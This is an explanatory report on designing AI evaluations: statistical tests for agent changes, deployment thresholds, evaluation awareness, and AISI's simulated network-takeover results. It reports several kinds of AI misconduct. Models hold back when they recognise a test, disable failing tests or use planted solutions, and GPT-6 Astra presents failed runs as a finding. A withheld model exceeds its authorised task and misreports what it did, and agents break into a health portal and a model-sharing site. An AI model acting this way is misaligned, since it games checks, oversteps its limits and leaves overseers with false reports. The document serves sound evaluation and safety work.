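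Other evidence strengthens the concern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally represent test prompts and real-use prompts differently, so researchers can detect the distinction without asking the models whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

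This complicates comparisons between usual and altered conditions. If an agent recognises both versions as tests and is equally careful in each, both scores may be too high, but the gap between them may still be accurate. If only one version looks like a test, the gap combines the effect of the altered conditions with the effect of recognising a test. An absurdly forged receipt may make the agent more cautious than usual, so that it looks more resistant to fraud than it is. Typing mistakes may make a message look more like a real customer's, so a lower score could reflect less careful behaviour rather than trouble with the spelling.

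Li and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside a benchmark's results, how easily models can recognise it as a test. For a stress test, it would make sense to report this separately for the usual and altered versions. If both versions look equally artificial, recognition is a less likely explanation for the difference in results.

### Stress-testing the evaluation itself

Testers can also keep the task the same and change the procedure that produces the score. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) examined shortcuts that evaluators use to save money. It tested three open models on 2,000 questions from BBQ, the bias benchmark that includes questions like the one about Maria and John at the gym, and on 1,998 questions from a version with pictures. The reference procedure used every question, processed them one at a time and stored each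 model's numbers at 16-bit precision.

| Shortcut | Change in accuracy | Energy compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | At most 0.35 points | Lower in five of six cases |
| 8-bit precision | At most 0.75 points | 1.8 to 4.3 times as much |
| 4-bit precision | A fall of 2.4 to 7.1 points in five of six cases, a rise of 1.1 in the other | Mixed |
| Half the questions | A fall of 0.3 to a rise of 1.3 points on average | About half |

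Larger batches were the safest shortcut. Lower precision saved less than its reputation suggests, and the 8-bit versions used more energy in every case.

The results for models compressed to 4 bits show why evaluators should look beyond total accuracy. On the text questions, Gemma-4-12B lost 7 points of accuracy overall. It lost 14.4 points on questions that gave enough information for an answer, but hardly changed on questions where the right answer was that nobody could tell. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the opposite pattern, losing 9.1 points on the unanswerable questions and almost none on the others. Gemma's measured bias also fell slightly, so an evaluator who looked only at the bias score would have reported an improvement.

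Cutting the number of questions reduced energy use proportionally, but scores depended more on which questions were chosen as the set shrank. El Kady and colleagues built five versions of the half-size set and five of the smallest, which had about an eighth of the questions. The five scores varied more at the smallest size in all 18 comparisons, which covered three measures, three models and two benchmarks. Sampling theory predicts this increase, since scores on random eighths should vary about 2.6 times as much as scores on random halves, even if there is nothing unusual about the questions.

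The researchers used only one judging model and one type of hardware, so they don't know whether another judge would have found the same changes in bias. They also didn't set a limit on how much change is acceptable. A half-point error is harmless when the shop is choosing between agents that score 70% and 90%, but it could decide the result if a contract requires 90% and the agent scores 90.2%.

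## Which design should guide a team's decisions about its own system?

Most decisions about an AI system are small and made by the team that runs it. The shoe shop's engineers might reword an instruction on Monday and replace a search tool on Wednesday, and each time they have to decide whether to keep the change, which is mainly a relative decision. Much less often, the shop has to make the absolute decision of whether the agent should answer refund requests at all.

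### Keeping or rejecting one change

To judge a change, the engineers should run the old and new versions on the same tasks, several times each. Suppose the agent passes half the tasks with probability 0.9 and the rest with 0.3, as in the earlier suite. If each version got its own 100 tasks, with five runs of each, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of 4.9 points, partly because one version might be given harder tasks. If both versions run the same 100 tasks, the standard error falls to 2.4 points, provided the change affects all tasks about equally.

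The rerun has to include the old version. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of success on each of 100 requests and fails about ten of them in one pass. If an engineer then changes the wording and reruns only those ten, about nine will succeed even if the new wording is no better than the old.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used two paired tests that suit this kind of decision. For McNemar's test, they counted a task as reliably solved if the agent passed it on every run. If b tasks become reliable after a change and c tasks stop being reliable, the test statistic is:

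χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 15 tasks become reliable and five stop being reliable, the statistic is 100/20, or 5, and the change probably helped. If 30 become reliable and 20 stop, the net gain is still ten tasks, but the statistic is only 100/50, or 2. Some tasks change in each direction by chance, so a net gain of ten is weaker evidence when 50 tasks have changed than when 20 have. When fewer than about 25 tasks change, an exact calculation is safer. Twelve gains and four losses give a statistic of 4.0, just over the threshold, but 16 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 7.7% of the time.

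McNemar's test misses a task that improves from one success in five trials to four. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the change in the number of successes on each task. Testers drop the tasks with no change, rank the others by the size of the change, and add up the ranks of the gains. Suppose five tasks change by +3, +2, +2, +1 and −1. The two smallest changes share ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5. The next two get 3.5 each, and the largest gets 5. The gains add up to 13.5 out of 15, against an expected 7.5 if the change to the system had no effect. But five tasks are too few for a verdict, because all five would move in the same direction 6.25% of the time by chance.

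The engineers should choose between the Wilcoxon and McNemar tests before they see the results, because accepting a change that passes either test lets through more changes that don't help. Wilcoxon suits a team that wants more successes overall, and McNemar suits one that needs the same request to succeed every time.

### Changes that helped one model and hurt another

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues applied these tests to agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The tasks came from OSWorld, a public suite of desktop work. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers then tried several ways to make agents more consistent and compared three runs per task before and after each change.

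| Change | Net change in tasks solved on all three runs |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0, with arithmetic that doesn't depend on batch size | Qwen3-VL-8B −20, OpenCUA +20, UI-TARS-1.5 +19 |
| The same, plus one plan reused on every run | Qwen3-VL-8B −1*, OpenCUA +23, UI-TARS-1.5 +14 |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 +48, Claude Sonnet 4.6 +22, Kimi 2.5 +9* |
| Clearer instructions, then a plan drawn from earlier runs | GPT-5 +15*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 −15, Kimi 2.5 +19 |

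*Not significant by McNemar's test. The last row is measured against clearer instructions alone.*

Removing randomness made two of the models more reliable and one less reliable. A team that read about the OpenCUA result and copied the setting for Qwen would have made its agent worse. Even at temperature 0, OpenCUA's average success rate was 25.9%, but it solved only 18.0% of tasks in all three runs, so something outside the model was still changing the outcomes. Cosmetic changes to the desktop can change outcomes in this way. When two of Claude's three runs used altered desktops, the share of tasks it solved all three times fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

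Clearer instructions helped all three models that got them. Kimi's net gain of nine reliable tasks could be luck, but its successes over three runs rose by an average of 0.14 per task, which was statistically significant on a Wilcoxon test. The researchers also let agents retry up to five times. Retries worked better when a simulated user explained what was wrong. For GPT-5 and Claude, clear instructions at the start worked slightly better than retries without an explanation.

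A real team would probably gain less from rewriting its instructions. The researchers wrote the clearer versions after consulting the code that scored the tasks, and the simulated user had access to the scoring too. The shop has no such code for a live customer, but it knows its refund policy and can write it out in full. The study also reports 24 comparisons with two tests each, so two or three tests would be significant by chance even if no change had any effect. This is little reason to doubt a net gain of 48 tasks, but a loss of 15 is worth rechecking.

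### What to try first

A team improving an agent may do better to start with the information it gives the agent than with the model. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as using images to estimate the redshift of galaxies, which is related to their distance. The agent could use a published specialist model for each task but had to work out how to run it. The researchers varied the information in the prompt, whether the agent reasoned in writing, how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer, its time limit, and the size of its model. They ran each of the 432 combinations five times on every task.

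Information had the largest effect on all three tasks where the specialist was better than the agent's own model. Going from the least to the most helpful level of information moved the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the run-to-run standard deviation, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 times for model size. Better-informed agents were also cheaper and faster.

This ranking depends partly on how far the researchers moved each setting. Information ranged from no hint to a full recipe for the task, while the three models came from one family. With Claude Sonnet 5 instead, the time limit had the largest effect. The settings also affected one another. More time made all three models finish more often, but it lowered the average score of finished runs for the small and medium models and raised it for the large one. So if the shop switches to another model, its engineers should retest earlier changes instead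 of assuming they still help.

Telling an agent more strongly to check its work had little effect. The share of runs that compared the answer with some reference was 19% with the weakest instructions and 22% with the strongest. When the researchers added a tool that scored the answer, that share roughly tripled and scores improved. The tool had access to the correct solutions, so a checking tool without them would help less, but the shop could still build one that compares each proposed refund with the order record.

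The fourth task, an astronomy quiz, shows the risk of testing only elaborate versions of a system. The agent's own model scored 96.7% unaided, and the specialist scored 67.1%. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. A team that had included the plain model in its comparison would have seen immediately that it scored highest.

Single runs were a poor guide to all of this. In 42% of the cases, the same configuration finished the task on some runs but not on others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations accounted for 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for the other 53.9%. By the reliability formula from generalizability theory, the reliability of one run is 0.46, and that of the average of five runs is 0.461/(0.461 + 0.539/5), or 0.81.

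### When the scores are too close

Many comparisons end without a clear winner. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, ran two complete agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, once each on the same 100 prompts. OpenClaw fully completed 31% and NanoBot 25%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to 15 points, so a team could not safely choose OpenClaw for its six-point lead.

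Resource use can settle such a case. On 23 prompts that the researchers measured in more detail, each system fully completed 26%, but OpenClaw typically took three times as long as NanoBot and used 19 times as much memory at its peak. NanoBot did at least as well as OpenClaw with fewer resources on 18 of the 23 prompts, but both systems failed on ten of those, so the savings there weren't useful.

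Kryukov and Petrov (2026) got a similar result from 63 runs per model over 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 runs at a total cost of $75, Claude Opus 5 passed 58 for $120, and Claude Fable 5 passed 57 for $146. The test is far too small for a difference of one run to show that one model is better, but a team that already uses Rails would have a good reason to try Claude Fable 5.1 first, because it was the cheapest.

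When the engineers find no difference in quality or cost, they should usually keep the old version, because they know its faults and every added instruction is one more thing to maintain.

### How many clean runs a deployment needs

Letting the agent answer customers on its own calls for evidence about its failure rate. The simplest evidence is a series of runs without a single failure. If the agent fails with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent runs cleanly is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit, testers need enough clean runs that an agent exactly at the limit would manage them no more than 5% of the time:

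(1 − limit)^n ≤ 0.05

For small limits, n is roughly 3 divided by the limit.

| Limit on the failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Testers have to set the number of runs and permitted failures in advance. If engineers repair the agent after a failure, it counts as a new agent and the testers must start counting again. Testers also can't keep running batches of 59 until one has no failures, because an agent that fails 5% of the time will produce such a batch about once in 20 attempts.

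The rule also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails 1% of the time, well under the 5% limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. Even an agent that fails 0.5% of the time, a tenth of the limit, gets rejected about a quarter of the time.

The calculation holds only if the runs resemble real use, so the shop should draw 59 different requests at random from its records and give the agent the same tools and permissions it will have with customers. The shop also needs a judge that detects failures. If the judge catches only half of them, 59 runs with no detected failures show that the failure rate is below 10%, not 5%.

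### What an error costs

The cost of a mistake determines which limit the shop needs. Suppose the agent saves $3 of a clerk's time per request. If a wrong refund costs $60 on average, including the time to sort it out, the agent breaks even when it gets 5% of refunds wrong. The break-even rate is 1% for a mistake that costs $300 and 0.1% for one that costs $3,000, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger. If clerks sometimes make the same mistakes, the shop can add their error rate to the agent's limit.

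An overall pass rate doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. The shop's agent fails 10% of requests. If eight in 100 requests end with an unnecessary handover that costs $3 and two end with a wrong refund, the failures cost an average of $1.44 per request, and the agent still saves money. If all ten failures were wrong refunds, they would cost an average of $6 per request and the agent would lose money, although its pass rate would still be 90%.

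Testing may be the wrong way to guard against the most expensive mistakes. Nearly 3,000 clean runs are a lot for a small shop. Its engineers could instead write the scaffold so that the agent can open only the orders of the customer whose identity it has checked. They could also lower the cap on refunds, which would reduce the cost of the worst mistake and let the shop accept a higher failure rate. They would still need to test that both limits work.

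### When another test is worth its price

A test has financial value only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the shop gets 20,000 requests a year and thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong and a 30% chance that it gets 8% wrong. Ignoring other failures, the agent would save $36,000 a year in the first case and lose $36,000 in the second. Without further testing, the shop should launch the agent, because the expected gain is $14,400 a year.

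A perfect test would save the shop from the bad agent 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.3 × $36,000, or $10,800 over the year, and no test of this question can be worth more. A test on 50 past requests, launching if at most two refunds are wrong, is worth about $6,400. Extending it to 100 requests and allowing up to four wrong refunds adds about $2,100, and unlimited testing could add only another $2,300. If each run costs $10, mostly for a clerk to check it, the second 50 requests cost $500 and are worth running, but within the next few hundred, extra requests soon cost more than they add.

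The clean-run rule can be too strict. On the same figures, an agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong would fail a 59-run test about 70% of the time, and rejecting it would cost the shop $36,000 a year. For ordinary financial losses, the shop should weigh expected costs. Requiring clean runs makes more sense for harms the shop has promised to keep below a fixed limit, such as leaks of personal data.

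### Screening with public scores

The shop first has to decide which agents are worth testing. It can use public benchmarks to rule out the clearly weak ones, but a single general score can hide differences that matter. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability but trailed it 164 to 167 on the software part of the index.

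A high general score also doesn't show that a model can do a particular organisation's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of the six, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

In a similar test in October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items in Epoch's marking scheme. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failure because an employee who handed in such work would have to redo or revise it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task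 from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and its staff now partly automate that step. Whether a model could do one kind of work to their standard was a better guide for them than how the models ranked.

### From the shortlist to a limited launch

The shop might use public scores and prices to cut a dozen agents to three. It then draws 100 past requests at random and runs each agent five times on every request, for 1,500 runs in total. These trials show which agent does best on the shop's own requests and which requests that agent fails only some of the time. The engineers then use paired tests to improve the winning agent, first testing a fuller written refund policy.

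Next they stress test the agent against faults the shop has met before or has good reason to expect. They make the payment service time out, rewrite complaints as hurried customers would, and attach forged receipts. They record completed refunds, safe handovers and wrong payments separately. If the agent pays twice after a time-out, they fix that and also repeat the earlier trials, since the fix may have broken something else.

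A limited launch then shows how the agent performs in conditions that no test can fully copy. At first the agent drafts every refund and a clerk approves it. With about 400 requests a week, the shop collects 299 supervised cases in less than a week and 2,995 in about seven and a half weeks. Clerks who approve hundreds of correct drafts may stop reading them closely, so the shop should include some drafts that it knows are wrong. If the clerks catch 80% of those, the upper limit on the agent's error rate that a clean record supports is 25% higher than it would be if they caught every error.

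Once the agent pays refunds alone, the shop still has to look for mistakes, because a customer who received too much money is unlikely to complain. Staff could check 50 random conversations a week and return to clerk approval if four or more contain a wrong refund. An agent that gets 2% of conversations wrong would trigger this rule in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If its error rate rose to 8%, it would trigger the rule in 57% of weeks and would almost certainly be caught within a month or so. The checks have to continue for as long as the shop rents its model, because the company that hosts the model may change it at any time.

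### Small tests and overfitted ones

A small test of a team's own can show that models are far below a standard, but it is weak evidence about which of two good models is better. Epoch's October test had 11 tasks, and each model got one attempt at each, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of 9 points, so chance alone could produce a lead of 15 points.

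But a precise score on 500 public coding problems may differ greatly from the agent's success rate on refund requests, and the size of the difference is unknown. The 100 requests from the shop's records give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of at most about 5 percentage points.

Overfitting is the more serious objection. Suppose the engineers try 20 wordings that make no difference and run each once on the 100 tasks used earlier, where luck alone gives each score an error of 3.9 points. On average, the best of the 20 will look about 7 points better than a typical one. Five runs of each wording reduce this false gain to about 3 points, but more runs don't help if a wording really suits those 100 tasks and no others. In the flight-delay study, two-thirds of the agents' improvement disappeared on data from another year.

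The usual defence is to set some tasks aside. The shop could draw 300 past requests, let the engineers work with 100, and keep 200 that none of them has read. It would then run the final version on those 200 once before the launch. If the engineers change the agent in response to the result, they have used the 200 requests for development, and the shop needs new ones for the next test.

A working business has plenty of new tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends picking tasks that people do regularly and testing AI on them repeatedly. The shop receives 400 new requests every week, so it can replace its test questions every month.

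Results can still be biased when the requests are fresh, because the engineers who built the agent also choose what counts as a correct refund. If they make the same mistake in the agent and in that definition, they may not notice it. A clerk who didn't help build the agent should therefore mark at least a sample of the conversations, without knowing which version produced them.

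## Which design should guide buyers, AI laboratories and governments?

If the shoe shop launches a bad agent, its clerks can take over again the next morning. Other decisions are harder to undo. A retail chain may sign a three-year contract, an AI company may release a model to the public, and a government may write a test into law.

| Decision | Claim it needs | Costlier error | Design that matters most |
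|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among systems | One system does the buyer's work better than the others, and well enough | Buying a system below the minimum standard | A benchmark suite drawn from the buyer's own work |
| Releasing a model | No serious risk exceeds its limit | Releasing a dangerous model | Stress tests that try hard to bring out the danger |
| Setting a public rule | A pass means the same thing whoever runs the test | Passing unsafe models across a whole industry | Replication |

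### Choosing among systems

Suppose the retail chain gets 100,000 requests a year and each failure costs it $12. Agent A gets 90% of requests right and agent B gets 88%, so choosing B by mistake would cost $24,000 a year. The chain tests both agents on the same 300 past requests. If A succeeds where B fails on 7% of requests, and B succeeds where A fails on 5%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2 percentage points, and B has about a 16% chance of scoring higher. The expected loss from choosing the higher scorer is therefore 16% of $24,000, or about $3,800 a year. If B were ten percentage points worse, choosing it would cost $120,000 a year, but it would almost never score higher on 300 shared requests.

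Large mistakes about rank are therefore rare, and small ones do little harm. Buying the best of three agents when none is good enough would be a worse mistake, and a ranking can't show whether any of them is good enough. The chain therefore also needs a minimum score, and it should check the winner on fresh requests because the top score partly reflects luck. If all three agents had a true success rate of 90%, the highest of their scores on 300 requests would be too high by up to about 1.5 percentage points on average.

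The right minimum depends on who checks the agent's work. In comments on NIST's draft guidance, researchers at Princeton University say that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable when a person reviews its work but inadequate when it acts alone. The chain could write the minimum and the test into the contract and require a retest whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Why one success can outweigh many failures

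An AI company deciding on a release has to consider what someone who wants to cause harm could do with the model. One well-documented success can prove that a dangerous ability exists. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in three of ten attempts. The seven failures don't weaken the claim that the model has the ability, and an attacker could try again. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Someone assessing a dangerous ability should therefore look at pass@k, whereas the shop looks at pass^k because it wants its agent to succeed every time.

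Testers should read the transcript of a success before announcing it, to check that the success is genuine. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may search for answers online, disable failing tests or find solution files left in the test environment.

Failures are harder to interpret because the lack of an ability is only one possible cause.

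| Why a model may fail | How testers can check |
|---|---|
| It succeeds only rarely | Run it more times |
| The run ended too soon | Raise the limits on time and tokens until results stop improving |
| The prompt or scaffold suited it badly | Try several, including the developer's own |
| Its safeguards refused the task | Test a version without them |
| It recognised the test and held back | Read the transcripts and make the test more realistic |
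| The task was impossible as built | Have an expert complete it |
| The task needed a different skill | Add new kinds of task |

More runs address only the first of these. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. A thousand failures in a thousand runs would reduce that limit to about 0.3%, but only for the same task, scaffold and budget. Evaluators also can't tell from transcripts whether a model held back, because, as the network points out, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

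Most of the other checks belong to capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do. The network advises evaluators to make these adjustments on one set of tasks and report results from another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. A suite of 100 tasks would then leave about 25 for the score, and a model that fails all 25 could still have a success rate as high as 11% on tasks of that kind. A small suite therefore needs a different split or more tasks. The split protects a reported rate from overfitting. It matters less for showing that a model has an ability, because a genuine success on a tuning task also shows that.

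Counting the steps a model completes shows how close it is to finishing, so it can give earlier warning than a pass-or-fail score, which shows no progress until a model completes the whole task. In The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

### A hardened network and two successful models

AISI then built harder simulated networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes the results on the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger protections than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave the models the goal of taking administrative control of the research part of the network, and they had to work out how to do it themselves.

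| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Twelve successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network at 78% or more, with 95% confidence. The figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out any runs that didn't finish. If some of those stopped because the model was stuck, its success rate would be lower, but it would still have the ability.

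The result shows that two models can take over this network, as AISI built it, without human help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several reasons not to claim more. The most important is a setup error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so they could skip breaking into the outer machines. We don't know whether they could have broken into those machines. The error probably didn't make the rest easy, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but this argument works only if Sol's runs had the same error.

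The network had automated protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. A security team would have had 15 hours to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run and nearly two days to notice a typical GPT-6 Astra run. The test can't show whether a team would have noticed, or whether the models would have been more careful if one had been watching. AISI could find out by repeating the runs with the error fixed, and then again with defenders added. If it made both changes at once, it couldn't tell which had caused any drop in the success rate.

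Zero Energy is also small and has no real users. It runs entirely on the company's own machines, which AISI says is unusual today. Real networks may be harder to attack because they use cloud-based security tools, or easier because they contain old, forgotten equipment. AISI also had to switch off one of the operating system's protections because it worked badly in the simulation. On the other hand, Zorz reports that AISI thinks better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

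The token budget may have mattered a great deal. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. One run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, or roughly 22 million tokens at the same average price. In its tests on The Last Ones, AISI gave three older models an average of 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have scored zero on Zero Energy with a limit of 10 million, and a reader might have concluded that it lacked the ability. Doubling a limit of 2.5 million tokens barely helped in the joint cybersecurity tests of 2025, but testers can't assume that results will stay flat at much larger budgets.

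Irregular, a security company, had already found a large improvement using different tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on challenges labelled easy, 15% to 30% on medium and 17% to 39% on hard. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite. Since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, and the zero on Elite is weak evidence of a limit on the models' abilities. AISI and Irregular didn't repeat each other's tests, but both found that GPT-6 Astra was much stronger than its predecessor, so the gap is unlikely to have come from a quirk of one set of tasks.

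### Releasing a model

A company can respond to this asymmetry by treating a dangerous ability as present until tests show otherwise. OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-6 Astra. Its safety framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Before the release, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" and increased its testing of the model's safeguards. After further evaluations, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that the model did meet the threshold.

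According to Constantin, AISI said its results support the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The results apply mostly to the second route, because the models attacked a hardened target with only a goal to guide them. A test on one simulated network provides little evidence about the first route, which involves many real systems.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards two days after announcing the rating. With the ability proven, the argument about release moved to whether anyone could get past the safeguards. The claim that no one can is another claim of absence, and just as hard to establish. AISI's result isn't evidence for or against it, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. A method that reliably defeats the safeguards would disprove the claim, but failed attempts would support it only as far as the people who made them were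 skilled and persistent.

Releasing a dangerous model usually does more harm than holding back a safe one. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't undo the damage done in the meantime. It can't withdraw an open model, because anyone may have kept a copy.

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would hold back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) calls this a delay, but *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the launch and would work on making its next models safer. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less prone to laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*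 (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of both.

The two accounts describe different standards, since doing worse than the previous model is a relative failure and missing the bar is an absolute one. A company that required only that each model be no worse than the last could keep releasing models that exceed their instructions, as long as the problem didn't grow. Jain's quoted statements give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far below the bar the model fell or how certain OpenAI was of the result.

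These tests measured how a model tends to behave, not what it is able to do. One case of an agent exceeding its authority proves that it can happen, but hardly any company could promise that it never will, so the decision depends on how often it happens and how much harm it does. Comparing low rates takes many runs. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,400 runs of each model, by the sample-size formula for repeated trials. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100 incidents a day if users gave the model a million tasks a day. Testers therefore also need stress tests that deliberately give the agent a reason to exceed its authority, such as a task it could finish faster by using a password without permission.

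Tests may not have been the only reason for the decision. Stanciuc mentions that one of OpenAI's agents got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that others broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a month later. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before. The wait was short, since OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the start of October. The company lost some sales and users lost some useful work, but those losses look small beside the harm from an agent that gives the people who rely on it false reports of what it has done.

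### Outside evaluators inside the companies

A claim that an AI system lacks some property depends heavily on how hard evaluators looked and how much access they had, and a company has a commercial reason to stop looking. Two companies have now let outsiders work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. The company compared the six to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

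OpenAI followed with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access could strengthen several evaluation designs. An evaluator inside the company may be able to rescore original transcripts, test a version without safeguards, or try a different scaffold before a launch. But this work counts as replication only if the evaluator repeats a test, and finding no problems within an agreed scope is not evidence about anything outside it. METR's presence at both companies should make their results easier to compare, but a mistake in its methods could affect both.

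The publication limits matter most when they delay a report. AISI isn't part of these agreements, but its work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how long after a launch a report can appear. It tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about five days later. The public report appeared on 1 December. OpenAI could have used the results before the launch if it had them, but buyers went without them for nearly two weeks. Redactions do less harm if the evaluators can state what kind of information is missing and whether it would change their conclusion.

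### Setting a public rule

A government that sets a rule needs a test that gives the same result whichever laboratory runs it. Suppose the law requires a score of 85%, and scores vary as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points for a single run at a single laboratory. About 28% of laboratories would fail a system whose true score is 87%, and the same share would pass one whose true score is 83%. If the developer of the weaker system tried five laboratories and reported only the best result, it would have an 80% chance of a pass.

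If the rule instead required the average of two runs at each of five laboratories, the weaker system's chance of passing would fall to about 8%. The government could also choose the laboratory itself or require developers to report every test they commission. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that governments without well-designed evaluations risk relying on "incomplete, misleading, or selectively reported information".

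Replication can't fix a rule that relies on the wrong measurement, because every laboratory would agree on a meaningless score. A bad rule does more damage than a bad purchase because every developer has to follow it, many will train their models to pass the required test, and it may take years to repeal. A rule that is too strict also does harm, since it can keep useful systems off the market without making anyone safer.

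Tests named in a law can also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, shortly before a US deadline of 1 August for new testing standards, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that leading models were outgrowing the benchmarks for hacking. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A law that named Zero Energy as its hardest test would have been out of date before it passed. Lawmakers can avoid this by specifying which property to test and how to choose the tasks, and leaving the tasks themselves to a body that can replace them.

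### What the official texts ask for

No official text covers all four designs in equal depth.

| Text or programme | Main design | What it leaves out or open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Benchmark suites, with advice on repeated trials | Most stress testing, and other kinds of evaluation |
| International network's best practice | Benchmark suites and repeated trials | Red-teaming, agents, tendencies to misbehave, and interpretation of results |
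| NIST's TEVV-Athlon | Any, as each organisation chooses | How to compare one organisation's results with another's |
| NIST's programme of undisclosed test data | Benchmark suites with secret data | Performance in a buyer's own conditions |

NIST AI 800-2, voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmarks, opened for comment in January 2026. It appears not to be final, since the international network's July 2026 document still links to the draft. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, but also asked procurement specialists for comments. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and expects to publish guidelines on other types of evaluation.

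The Princeton researchers argue that NIST's draft neglects reliability. As they describe it, NIST treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, along with tests under reworded instructions, changed data formats and tool failures. They cite their own study of agents, as well as aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target that depends on how bad its failure would be.

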